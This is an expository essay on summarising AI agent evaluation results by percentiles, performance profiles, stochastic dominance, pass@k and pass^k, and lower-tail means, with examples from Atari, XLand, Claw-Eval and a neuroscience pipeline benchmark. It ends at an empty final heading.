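Evaluators of language-model agents have less reason to ignore the top of the curve. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) tested three agents, Codex, DSH and OpenClaw, on 62 tasks scored from 0 to 100, and reports the mean and the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Removing execution efficiency from the score increased the average improvement of Codex and DSH over OpenClaw, but DSH still scored below OpenClaw at the 10th percentile. The mean doesn't show this difference, which would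 matter to someone choosing between the two for routine work.

The 90th percentile helps distinguish an agent that is mediocre everywhere from one that is excellent in some environments. C and D have similar means, but C's 10th and 90th percentiles are 0 and 1, while D's are both 0.3. Real agents can be almost as uneven as C. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, describes an agent with an overall success rate of 43.1% that succeeded on 61.3% of social forum tasks and 14.6% of content management tasks. The survey recommends reporting the variance across categories as well as the overall score, because variance alone cannot separate an agent that scores 10% everywhere from one that scores 85% everywhere. A low and a high percentile together show both how good the agent is and how widely its scores vary.

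The percentile curve is useful only if scores can take intermediate values. If an agent can only pass or fail each task, a success rate of 43.1% gives a curve that is 0 up to about the 57th percentile and 1 after that. The 10th percentile is 0 for every agent that fails more than a tenth of the tasks, and the curve contains no more information than the success rate. Evaluators who have only passes and failures can instead take percentiles over the success rates of categories, or of single tasks that the agent has tried many times.

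Levels with a weak reference also affect the 90th percentile more than any other part of the curve. In the earlier example, the reference return on 20 hard levels was far too low, so the agent scored 1.6 on those levels and its 90th percentile was also 1.6. A very high 90th percentile is a good reason to check the references on the levels that produced it.

### Performance profiles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the performance profile, a refinement of the graph that Bellemare and colleagues drew for Atari games. For each score τ, it plots the share of results above τ. If an agent has N results on each of M levels, and x is a single result, then

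profile(τ) = (number of results x with x > τ) / (M · N).

The profile is the percentile curve turned on its side. It gives the share of results above each score τ, whereas the percentile curve gives the score at each position in the order. Agent A's profile is 0.85 from τ = 0 up to 0.9, where it drops to 0. B's is 1 up to 0.5, then 0.85 up to 0.75, then 0. The height at τ = 0 is the participation, and the median is the score at which the profile crosses one half. If no score is negative, the area under the profile is the mean: 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 for A, and 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.7125 for B.

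The N results per level usually come from N separate training runs, and the paper pools them instead of averaging them first. If one run scores 0 on a level and another scores 1, their average of 0.5 looks like moderate success in both runs. Pooling keeps both scores, so the failed run still appears in the profile.

The paper also examines single-number summaries and criticises the mean because a few outlying tasks can dominate it. On the Atari benchmark, the agents DreamerV2 and M-IQN score more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. The median avoids this problem but depends on the values of at most two scores and varies a lot from one set of training runs to the next. The paper instead proposes the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and less variable than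 the median.

The paper suggests replacing the mean with the optimality gap, the average amount by which results fall short of a target γ (1 by default). Results above the target count as a shortfall of zero, so a very high score on one level cannot offset failure on another. The paper also recommends reporting how likely one agent is to beat the other on a randomly chosen task. The values of these measures for A and B are as follows.

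| | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap, γ = 1 | Optimality gap, γ = 0.5 | Levels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.235 | 0.075 | 85% |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.2875 | 0 | 15% |

The interquartile mean does not reflect A's failures, because the bottom quarter it discards contains all 15 zeros. That quarter could contain ten more zeros without changing the result. The paper is right that nearly 50% zeros would lower the interquartile mean severely, but failures on a tenth of levels fall entirely within the part it discards. The optimality gap includes the zeros. With the target at 1, A still has the smaller gap, because neither agent exceeds 1 and the gap is therefore one minus the mean. A lower target gives more weight to the worst levels, and B has the smaller gap for any target below about 0.84.

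Such reversals also happen with real agents. On Atari, the paper found that the ranking of algorithms depended on whether it used the median, the interquartile mean or the optimality gap. It concludes that recent algorithms mostly improved relative to humans on average but seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level.

### Dominance

All these summaries can disagree because each one weighs the parts of the curve differently. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, the weights no longer matter. Stooke and colleagues build their definition of "better" on this. Agent X is better than agent Y if and only if

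perc_X[k] ≥ perc_Y[k] for every k, and perc_X[k] > perc_Y[k] for at least one k.

In XLand, k runs from 0 to 50. If k runs from 0 to 100, the rule is first-order stochastic dominance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* states the same condition in terms of profiles, requiring X's profile to be at least as high as Y's at every score and higher at some score.

Let a utility function u give the value of each score to some user, and suppose only that u is increasing, so a higher score is always worth more. If X dominates Y over the whole curve, then X's average utility is at least as high as Y's for every such function. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) takes this result from economics.

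This is easiest to see when both agents have the same number of scores. X's lowest score is at least as high as Y's lowest, X's second lowest is at least as high as Y's second lowest, and so on. Applying u doesn't change the order of the scores, so X's utility is at least as high as Y's at each position, and so is its average utility. Conversely, if X's curve is below Y's at any point, some user will prefer Y. Suppose there are 100 levels, and X's 10th lowest score is 0.2 while Y's is 0.5. Y scores at least 0.5 on at least 91 levels, and X does so on at most 90, so a user who needs a score of at least 0.5 and cares very little about anything else prefers Y. If the curves cross, then, users can disagree about which agent is better.

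If one agent dominates another, people can therefore agree to choose it even if they weigh failure and excellence very differently. Its mean score is also at least as high, since the mean is the average utility of someone who values every point of score equally.

This result has two limits. First, it holds only if the value of a score does not depend on the level it comes from. Suppose X scores 1 on a driving level and 0.2 on a medical one, while Y scores 0.1 and 0.9. X's sorted scores are 0.2 and 1, and Y's are 0.1 and 0.9, so X dominates, but a hospital would still want Y. Second, scores at the same percentile can come from different levels, so the gap between two curves does not show the improvement on each level. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* points out that it compares the agents' percentiles with each other and does not take percentiles of the improvement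 on each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* plots AdA's whole score distribution for different numbers of attempts per level, and reports that extra attempts improve performance on over 80% of the test set. If that figure comes from the gap between the curves, it counts positions in the sorted list, and the share of individual levels that improved could be different.

The result also requires comparing the whole curve. If the rule covers only the lower half, dominance guarantees only a higher average utility over each agent's own worst half of levels. For example, D dominates C under XLand's rule, but C has the higher mean, and the mean is one of the increasing utilities. The restriction makes it easier for one agent to dominate another, but it weakens the conclusion. Checking only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles weakens it further, because the curves may cross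 between those points or below the 10th.

### When neither agent dominates

Dominance is rare in benchmarks with many tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* finds that profiles often cross at several points. On Atari, for example, the IQN algorithm appears better than Rainbow at scores above twice the human level and worse below that.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B is ahead up to the 15th percentile and A is ahead from the 16th. Restricting the comparison to the lower half doesn't settle it, and neither does using XLand's three percentiles, since B wins at the 10th and A wins at the 20th and 50th. Choosing between them therefore requires a tie-break. When Stooke and colleagues had to pick a single agent at the end of each later generation, they took the one with the highest 10th percentile, which here is B. AdA's usual measure, the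 20th percentile, gives A. Two teams at the same company, both looking at the weak end of the curve, would choose different agents because A fails on 15% of the levels, which is between their two cut-offs.

The AdA paper also used a dominance rule to choose training settings. It ranked one agent above another only if the first agent's median score over hand-written levels was at least as high for each of six numbers of attempts. It used Nash averaging to turn this comparison into a single number, and states that agents tie if neither dominates the other. Nash averaging as Balduzzi and colleagues define it does not guarantee this. For example, neither A nor B dominates the other, but their Nash ratings are 0 and 0.5.

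### Weaker forms of dominance for language models

Nitsure and colleagues faced the same problem with language models. They scored 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic measures of how well each output matched the expected one, and found no clear order in the percentile curves. They propose two ways to relax the rule.

The first is second-order dominance, which compares the average score over the worst p% of levels (the lower-tail mean) for every p. All users with increasing, concave utility agree with it. These users prefer higher scores, but value an extra point less when the score is already high. Second-order dominance does not settle the choice between A and B, because the lower-tail mean at p = 100 is the ordinary mean, where A is ahead. With 24 hard levels instead of 15, B also has the higher mean and second-order dominates A, although their percentile curves still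 cross.

The other relaxation is "almost" dominance, which tolerates a limited amount of crossing. For the claim that X dominates Y, the violation ratio is

ε = Σ (Y's lead over X)² / Σ (difference between X and Y)²,

where both sums run over all percentiles and Y's lead counts as zero wherever X is ahead. A ratio of 0 means full dominance, and the ratios for "X over Y" and "Y over X" add up to 1. For B over A the ratio is 0.34. Nitsure and colleagues tried limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, so B would almost dominate A at the loosest of these and not at the other two. Applying the same formula to the running totals behind second-order dominance gives 0.21, which also passes at 0.25.

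This result depends heavily on the squaring. B leads by a large margin (0.5) at a few levels, while A leads by a small margin (0.15) at many, and squaring favours the larger margin. Without squaring, and with a limit of one half, the test would be equivalent to comparing means, and A would win. Almost dominance therefore includes a judgement about how much worse one big failure is than several small ones, and that judgement is harder to see than when an evaluator simply chooses a percentile.

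To rank many models without choosing a limit, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratios against all the others. They compare the result with mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. Flan-T5 ranked sixth of 12 by win rate but close to last under all the other rankings, because its bad outputs were very bad and win rate ignores the size of a loss. For the same reason, win rate would favour A over B, by 85 levels to 15.

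The choice between first-order and second-order dominance does not always change the ranking. In a second experiment, Nitsure and colleagues ranked five open models by how toxic their text was, using about 20,000 prompts and ten completions per prompt. Both orders gave the same ranking on the full set, with MosaicML's MPT 30b best and the largest Llama 2 model worst. The choice of prompts had more effect. MPT ranked first on the toxic prompts, but the smallest Llama 2 model ranked first on the harmless ones.

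## How failure on a minority of levels shows up

Agent A, which scores 0 on 15 levels and 0.9 on the other 85, is hypothetical. Some of the best Atari agents of the late 2010s had a similar profile, playing most games superbly but making almost no progress on a few.

### Atari before and after Agent57

Researchers usually test a learning method on 57 Atari games. They train a separate agent on each game with the same settings, so the 57 scores describe the method rather than a single trained agent. The percentiles still work the same way. On the usual scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player's score.

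Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared their own method, Agent57, with several others. MuZero plans ahead using a learned model of the game. R2D2 learns from stored experience without such a model. Never Give Up (NGU), on which Agent57 builds, adds a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Human-normalised score, % | MuZero | R2D2 | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662 | 4,622 | 3,422 | 4,766 |
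| Median | 2,382 | 1,936 | 1,360 | 1,933 |
| 20th percentile | 171 | 215 | 226 | 325 |
| 10th percentile | 76 | 115 | 108 | 184 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03 | 50 | 64 | 117 |
| Mean with scores capped at 100 | 89.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Games above the human reference | 51 | 52 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median in the table, and it scored more than eleven times the human reference on about 60% of the games, but its 5th percentile score equals that of random play. On Beam Rider it scored 27,469%, which contributes 482 percentage points to its mean. On Venture it did no better than random play. Matching the human reference there would have raised its mean from 5,662% to 5,664%.

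The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below 0% as 0%, which makes it nearly the same as one minus the optimality gap. MuZero ranks last on this measure, and we can use it to work out how badly MuZero failed. A capped mean of 89.92% over 57 games is a total of 5,125 points. The 51 games above human level supply 5,100 of those, which leaves 25 points for the other six games, an average of about 4% of human level. MuZero had therefore learned almost nothing on most of those six. By the same calculation, R2D2 averaged 35% on the five games where it fell below human level.

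By these totals, MuZero scored about 25% or less on six games and above 100% on the other 51, so its 10th percentile of 76% must come from interpolating between the two groups. The convention used above for the percentile curve would take the sixth lowest score instead, which would make the 10th percentile about 25% at most. R2D2 lost on only five games, fewer than a tenth of the 57, so its 10th percentile is 115% and its failures appear only at the 5th percentile.

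Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trace the failures to two main difficulties. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward, and an agent that never finds a reward has little to learn from. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end, so the agent has to work out that missing a gate early in the run added five seconds to its time.

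NGU addresses the first difficulty but introduces failures elsewhere. NGU and MuZero each beat the human on 51 games, but not the same 51. In Surround, where R2D2 reaches the best possible score, NGU played about as well as chance. Two methods can have the same number of failures but different weaknesses, and neither the count nor the percentiles show this.

Agent57 trains 32 policies that differ in how much they explore and how heavily they weigh distant rewards. In each game, it chooses among them based on their recent returns there. No single setting would have worked for every game, since R2D2 with a very long horizon beat the human reference at Skiing but was unstable across the full set. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion to pass it on the last game, Skiing.

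Agent57 improved results at the bottom of the distribution, but not everywhere. A variant of R2D2 that can also adjust its horizon to each game has a higher mean (5,462%) and median (2,358%) than Agent57 and is ahead of it at the 30th percentile, but falls short of the human on three games.

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) later achieved this kind of breadth with far fewer frames. Their agent, MEME, beats the human reference on all 57 games after 390 million frames. They note that the planning agents with the highest means and medians still did poorly on Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. They also criticise a popular benchmark that allows only 400,000 frames per game, because this limit encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy.

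### Perfect in training, dangerous on new levels

An Atari agent is tested on the same game it trains on. When the test uses held-out levels, an agent can also play every training level flawlessly and fail on a new one. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using failures that are harmful within the game, not just unrewarded.

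Kenton and colleagues' simpler environment is a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava, and 0 if it does neither within 50 steps. In the harder version, it sees only part of the map at first and has to uncover the rest. They treat a timeout as an acceptable failure and lava as a catastrophe, which is a stronger sense of the word than in XLand.

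The agents trained until their performance on the training levels stopped improving. On unseen levels they never reached a perfect success rate, and when they missed the goal they often walked into the lava instead of timing out. An ordinary deep Q-network, a type of learning agent, still walked into the lava after training on 1,000 levels.

Two agents can have the same mean return but fail in different ways. The grid gives a return of 1 for solving a level, 0 for timing out and −1 for entering the lava. Suppose one agent solves 90 levels out of 100 and enters the lava on 10, while another solves 80 and times out on 20. Both have a mean return of 0.8 and a median of 1, but the 10th percentile is −1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

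The second environment, a simplified version of the platform game CoinRun, does not make that distinction. The agent earns 5 for reaching a coin and loses 5 whether it falls into lava or runs out of time, so no percentile of these returns can separate the dangerous failures from the harmless ones. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by recording how each episode ended and reporting the share of catastrophes alongside the share of levels solved.

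Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies. In the grid, averaging the judgements of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced catastrophes. So did a "blocker", a classifier that vetoes actions it considers dangerous. But with more than 100 training levels, the agent solved fewer levels with the blocker than without it, probably because the blocker was too cautious and stopped some episodes that would have ended well. An evaluator looking only at the share of levels solved would have rated this safer agent as worse.

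In CoinRun, combining five agents did not help significantly, whether they had trained on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the reason is the delay between a mistake and its consequence, since an agent that has jumped towards lava cannot change course in mid-air. With 10 training levels, disagreement among the five agents' estimates of how well the episode was going still helped to predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less for predictions further ahead and with more training levels.

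### A pass mark at the 5th percentile

A low percentile can also serve as a pass mark. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to write software for seven stages of an analysis of fruit-fly behaviour, from tracking flies in video to running the final statistical tests. For most stages, an agent developed its program on three videos, and the evaluators then ran it on 44.

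For each video e, the evaluators calculate a ratio r(e), which is at least 1 if the program meets a standard based on a scientist's own solution. The general rule for grading a trial is:

- green if the 5th percentile of r is at least 1,
- yellow if the mean of r is at least 1 but the 5th percentile is not,
- red if the mean is below 1.

With 44 videos, a green trial can fail on at most two. A yellow trial would have passed under a plain average.

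Horstmann and colleagues tested four combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with three trials per stage, or 84 trials in all. Of these, 48 were green. At most 7 of the other 36 were yellow, and the rest were red.

| Stage | Green trials out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 |
| Registration (putting positions on a common scale) | 8 |
| Keypoint tracking (locating 21 points on each fly) | 9 |
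| Computing behaviour features | 10 |
| Classifying walking | 11 |
| Segmenting each leg's steps | 2 |
| Statistical comparisons | 8 |

The mean and the 5th percentile therefore disagreed on few trials. The comparison doesn't apply to every trial, because keypoint tracking and walking classification have only one ratio for the whole test set, and the statistical stage has its own grading scheme. But even in the four stages that use the general rule, no more than 4 of 48 trials were yellow. Most failures were bad enough to show in the mean. In body tracking, the average scores were all below 0.05, where 1 is a pass.

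Averaging hid even more in the same study's registration stage, which has to meet several criteria at once, such as finding the correct centre and radius of the arena. The ratio for a video is its lowest ratio on any criterion, but the headline score caps each criterion's ratio at 2 and averages them. GPT-5.4, running in the Terminus-2 software, had a headline score of 1.89, close to the maximum, but did not earn green in any of its three trials. An agent can satisfy most of the criteria by a wide margin and still produce output that a scientist could not use.

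The grades also depend on how much error the evaluators tolerate. When Horstmann and colleagues halved the tolerance, all ten green trials in the feature stage failed, although the average score of the three best combinations fell only from about 1.85 to 1.76. Across the whole study, 88% of verdicts stayed the same.

Passing each stage separately did not mean that an agent could build the whole pipeline. GPT-5.4 in the Codex software passed keypoint tracking in all three isolated trials, but in none of the three trials that required every stage. The graders tested that stage independently of the earlier ones, so errors in those stages do not explain the drop. An evaluator who treats the stages as separate levels would miss this failure.

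### Never succeeding on some levels, or not always succeeding on any

A failed run may come from a level that the agent can never solve or from bad luck on a level that it usually solves, and one run per level isn't enough to distinguish them. For example, two more hypothetical agents might each run once on 100 levels, either passing or failing each level. Agent F always succeeds on 70 levels and never on the other 30, while Agent G has a 70% chance of success on every level. F would pass 70 levels, and G would pass about 70.

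Repeated runs separate them. Evaluators of language-model agents commonly use two measures. Pass@k is the share of levels on which the agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds every time. If pᵢ is the probability of success on level i and the runs are independent, the expected values are

pass@k = average over levels of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over levels of pᵢᵏ.

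| | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | 10th percentile of the levels' success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Agent G | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% | 70% |

F's three success figures are equal because repeating a level doesn't change its result, while G's spread apart as k grows. Which agent is more useful depends on whether someone can check the result. If a failed run is easy to recognise and repeat, G can complete almost every level. If nobody checks, F is more useful, provided its users know which 30 levels to avoid.

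*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 language models three times on each of 199 tasks that involve operating software services or advising a simulated client. A run passes if its score exceeds 0.75. Subtracting one measure from the other divides the tasks into three groups.

| Share of tasks, % | Never passed | Passed once or twice | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 70.4 |
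| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1 | 25.1 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

Sonnet and Gemini were equally likely to fail a task completely. The ten-point difference in their pass^3 comes entirely from tasks that Gemini completed on some attempts but not all. Sonnet's average score was somewhat higher, at 81.4 to Gemini's 77.3, but the averages don't show why. Opus had a slightly lower average than Sonnet but was more consistent.

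In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues made each call to the simulated services return an error or a delay with a fixed probability, which they raised in steps from 0 to 0.6. Pass@3 hardly changed, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Even Opus, the most resilient of the three models in the main experiment, dropped from about 71% to 56.5% on the service tasks. The faults mostly made the models less consistent on tasks they could already do, and seldom left them unable to do a task at all.

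Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, reports a larger gap. On 68 held-out office-style tasks with three runs each, the rate of success at least once was 66.4%, and the rate of success every time was 28.9%. How the tasks were chosen probably contributes to the gap. Xiao first tried candidate tasks on six models, removed those that were too easy or that the models failed identically, and favoured tasks on which the results differed. This suits a test meant to distinguish between agents, but it leaves out many tasks that an agent would always or never pass. Xiao describes the set as a stress test, not a representative sample of office work.

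Pass^k and low percentiles are both strict measures, but they can rank agents in opposite orders. Pass^k is a share of levels, while a percentile is the score at a given position in the sorted list of level scores. On pass^3, F scores 70% and G scores 34.3%, but at the 10th percentile of success rates, F scores 0% and G scores 70%. G does worse on pass^3 because pass^k penalises inconsistency on any level, and better at the 10th percentile because its failures are not concentrated in a minority of levels.

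Pass^3 corresponds to a point on a performance profile. If the evaluator keeps only the worst of three scores on each task, pass^3 is the share of tasks on which that worst score exceeds the pass mark. For Opus, the worst score is at or below 0.75 on 29.6% of tasks, so the 10th percentile of these worst scores is also at or below 0.75. Pass^3 would be the same whether that percentile were 0.7 or 0, so an evaluator has to sort the worst scores to find it.

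### Inspecting the bottom tenth

A low 10th percentile score does not show why the agent failed. To find out, the evaluator can keep the score for every level, sort the levels from worst to best, and examine the episodes in the lowest tenth one by one.

Before looking for what the levels in the bottom tenth have in common, it helps to run them again. After a single run of agent G, the bottom tenth consists entirely of levels on which it was unlucky, and it would succeed on about 70% of them on a second attempt. Any pattern among those levels would be a coincidence. Agent F would fail every level in its bottom tenth again, and levels that an agent keeps failing are the ones worth grouping by cause.

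Agents sometimes fail a level because the test is wrong. While developing their neuroscience tasks, Horstmann and colleagues noticed that agents consistently failed registration on particular recordings, and found that the reference solution had flipped coordinates there. Consistent failures in the feature stage led them to find a criterion that was too strict, and repeated work on the same stage uncovered a bug in the reference code for computing angles. An evaluator who had looked only at overall scores would probably have blamed the agents.

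The scoring scale can also put a level among an agent's lowest results. In Atari's Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human reference −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272. A perfect run would therefore have a human-normalised score of only 108%, which is below Agent57's 5th percentile. Skiing would be among Agent57's lowest results even if the agent played it perfectly. Weak references on hard levels cause the opposite problem by making poor results look good.

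The software around the model may also cause these failures. Xiao ran four models on the same 68 tasks in three agent runtimes, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions. The number of tasks a model passed every time differed by up to 13 between runtimes. If a group of failures disappears in another runtime, it does not show a general weakness of the model.

Failures that remain after these checks are more likely to reflect missing skills, and the groups they fall into can suggest what to change. In the Atari failures, for example, difficult exploration and delayed rewards called for different remedies. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues picked ten games that represented both problems and measured how much each part of Agent57 helped on them. Language-model agents can fail for a wider range of reasons. Ye and colleagues classified 648 cases in which a model failed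 a service task in all three runs. Each of the five most common causes accounted for more than 14% of the cases, so fixing any one of them would have left most of the failures in place. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 2.5%.

Grouping results by task type can reveal a sharper pattern. Ye and colleagues also tested nine models on tasks with images, documents and video. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall pass^3, 25.7%, but it scored 54.5% on documents and images and only 11.5% on video. Almost any percentile of its overall results would be a poor guide to how well it handles documents.

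Stooke and colleagues examined the XLand levels on which their final agent earned nothing and found a handful that people could not solve either. If all the zero-score levels are impossible, the flat stretch at the bottom of the percentile curve reflects the level generator and not the agent. But the agent earned nothing on 5% of the test set, which would be nearly 600 levels, so that handful is too little evidence to treat every zero as impossible.

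The hand-written levels showed more clearly what the agent could not do. It failed on some levels that require crossing a chasm or using more than one ramp. These failures could guide further training, since they suggest that the agent is weak at planning or building. Such levels are too rare in the generated test set to affect its 10th percentile, which is one reason to also look for failures deliberately.

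### Whether to remove impossible levels

Impossible levels make a percentile harder to interpret. If a share u of the levels, in per cent, is impossible and every agent scores zero on them, then for k above u the k-th percentile over all levels is roughly the

100 · (k − u) / (100 − u)-th percentile

over the solvable ones. With 5% impossible levels, the 10th percentile over the full set is about the 5th percentile over the solvable levels. XLand's 10th percentile may therefore be a stricter measure than its name suggests.

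Removing impossible levels solves the problem, but removing the wrong levels can hide the failures that the percentile should reveal. Agent B scores 0.5 on all 15 levels where agent A scores zero, so none of them is impossible. Suppose the evaluator nevertheless deletes six of them as impossible. A then fails on nine of the remaining 94 levels, and its 10th percentile, now the tenth lowest score, rises from 0 to 0.9. Its mean rises much less, from 0.765 to 0.814.

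A level that every known agent fails may still be solvable, and one agent's success is enough to prove that it is. Several leading Atari methods made almost no progress on Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, although human scores showed that both games were playable. Dropping every game on which those methods failed would have raised their low percentiles and removed two of the games that most needed attention. More recently, all 12 body-tracking trials in the neuroscience study failed to meet a standard that an existing fly-tracking program had set.

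Evaluators can also remove hard levels without meaning to. A level has no normalised score if the reference agents all earned zero on it. An evaluator who drops such levels removes every solvable level that was too hard for all the reference agents, along with any impossible ones. Xiao's removal of tasks that six models failed identically carries a similar risk. Some of those tasks may have had faulty checkers, but others may have exposed a weakness that all six models shared.

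The best evidence that a level is impossible is a flaw in the level itself, such as a contradictory goal or an unreachable object. Human failure is weaker evidence, because a person may lack time, practice or good controls. If the evidence is uncertain, the evaluator can publish the percentiles with and without the suspect levels, and list those levels with the reason for excluding each. The evaluator should use the same list for every agent and settle it before seeing how the agent under test performed.

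## What a percentile misses below its cut-off

On a test of 100 levels, lowering the nine scores below the 10th percentile does not change that percentile, so an agent can fail completely on nine levels and still have an excellent 10th percentile.

Agent H, another hypothetical agent, scores 0 on 8 levels and 0.9 on the other 92. Its mean is 0.828, and its 10th percentile is 0.9, the same as if it had scored 0.9 on every level. Its ten lowest scores are eight zeros and two 0.9s, so its average over the worst tenth of levels is only 0.18. In the next table, the number of zeros varies and every other score stays at 0.9.

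| Levels failed out of 100 | Mean | 10th percentile | Average of the worst 10 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 8 (Agent H) | 0.828 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.819 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 (Agent A) | 0.765 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tenth failure lowers the 10th percentile from 0.9 to 0 but lowers the mean by only 0.009. An agent with nine failures and an agent with ten are nearly the same, and a different random sample of levels could easily have reversed their order. The minimum drops to 0 at the first failure and stays there. The average of the worst ten falls by 0.09 with each failure until it reaches 0 at the tenth, so only the mean differs between an agent with ten failures and one with fifteen.

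### Value at risk and the lower-tail mean

Banks face the same problem with losses. Value at risk is a percentile of the losses on a portfolio, for example the loss that the portfolio exceeds on only 10% of days. Apart from the change of sign, it is the same measure as a low percentile score. The average of the worst results is the lower-tail mean, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and m = kn/100 a whole number,

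lower-tail mean at k% = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m.

This is the minimum when m = 1 and the ordinary mean when m = n, so k sets how strict the summary is.

The two measures can differ widely for real agents. Stooke and colleagues' final XLand agent had a 10th percentile of 0.82 but scored zero on 5% of the test levels. It therefore scored zero on half of its worst tenth of levels and at most 0.82 on the other half, so its lower-tail mean at 10% is at most 0.41.

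Risk theorists prefer the lower-tail mean partly because value at risk does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the cut-off, and partly because value at risk can make spreading a risk look worse than concentrating it. Suppose a second agent has the same scores as H but fails on a different eight levels. A user who cannot tell in advance which levels an agent will fail tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the two. The expected score is now 0.45 on 16 levels and 0.9 on the other 84. The mean is still 0.828 and no level has an expected score of 0 any more, but the 10th percentile has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45. The lower-tail mean has risen from 0.18 to 0.45.

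The lower-tail mean of such a mixture is never below the average of the two agents' own lower-tail means, because each agent's average over the mixture's ten worst levels is at least as high as its average over its own ten worst. A percentile of the mixture, however, can be below the average of the two agents' percentiles.

The lower-tail mean also has a convenient second formula:

lower-tail mean at k% = max over t of [ t − (100/k) · average of max(t − sᵢ, 0) ].

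The average inside the brackets is the optimality gap with target t, and the whole expression is highest when t is the k-th percentile. For H, the percentile is 0.9 and the gap is 0.072, which gives 0.9 − 10 × 0.072 = 0.18. The formula also works when kn/100 is not a whole number. It has no jumps, so it is easier to use in training than a percentile.

Averaging the worst levels still loses information. An agent that scores 0.18 on ten levels and 0.9 on the other 90 has the same mean and lower-tail mean as H, but it earns some reward on every level, while H earns none on eight. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) distinguishes the tail's magnitude, which the lower-tail mean captures, from its shape, which it does not. Statisticians describe the shape by how quickly results become rarer as they get worse beyond some high threshold. In a heavy tail, extreme results remain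 fairly common, while a bounded tail has a worst possible result. Normalised scores that stop at 0 are bounded, so shape matters more for costs or harms that have no upper limit. Estimates of shape can be unreliable, so the paper's protocol checks, among other things, how well the fitted curve matches the data and whether the estimate holds when the threshold changes.

### Why not report the minimum

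The minimum always shows the worst result in the test, but one impossible level keeps it at 0 for every agent. Stooke and colleagues rejected the minimum because it then gives no sense of progress and no signal to learn from.

The lower-tail mean can still improve when some of the levels in the tail are impossible. If five levels out of 100 are impossible, half of the worst tenth always scores 0, but the lower-tail mean at 10% can reach 0.5 if the agent scores 1 on every other level. If ten are impossible, both this mean and the 10th percentile stay at 0. An evaluator who suspects that 5% of levels are impossible should therefore choose a k well above 5.

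The percentile and the lower-tail mean come from the same sorted list, so reporting both takes almost no extra work. For agent B, which never scores below 0.5, both are 0.5. For H, the percentile is 0.9 and the lower-tail mean is 0.18, and a gap that wide is a reason to look at the levels below the cut-off.

### Failures too rare for a random sample

None of these summaries can reflect a failure that did not occur in the test. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that an evaluator who samples at random needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that an agent's failure rate is below ε. For example, if a car company decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million fault-free miles, it has to drive at least 100 million test miles before it can be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

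Simulations are cheaper, but they have the same difficulty. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing and counted any fall as a catastrophic failure. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would need more than 300,000 test episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A test as long as the training could therefore record no falls, and every percentile, the lower-tail mean and the minimum would then be perfect.

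Rare failures also make it hard to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 had not failed once by the end of random testing, so an evaluator could not have used the results to choose among those 36.

### Searching for levels that defeat the agent

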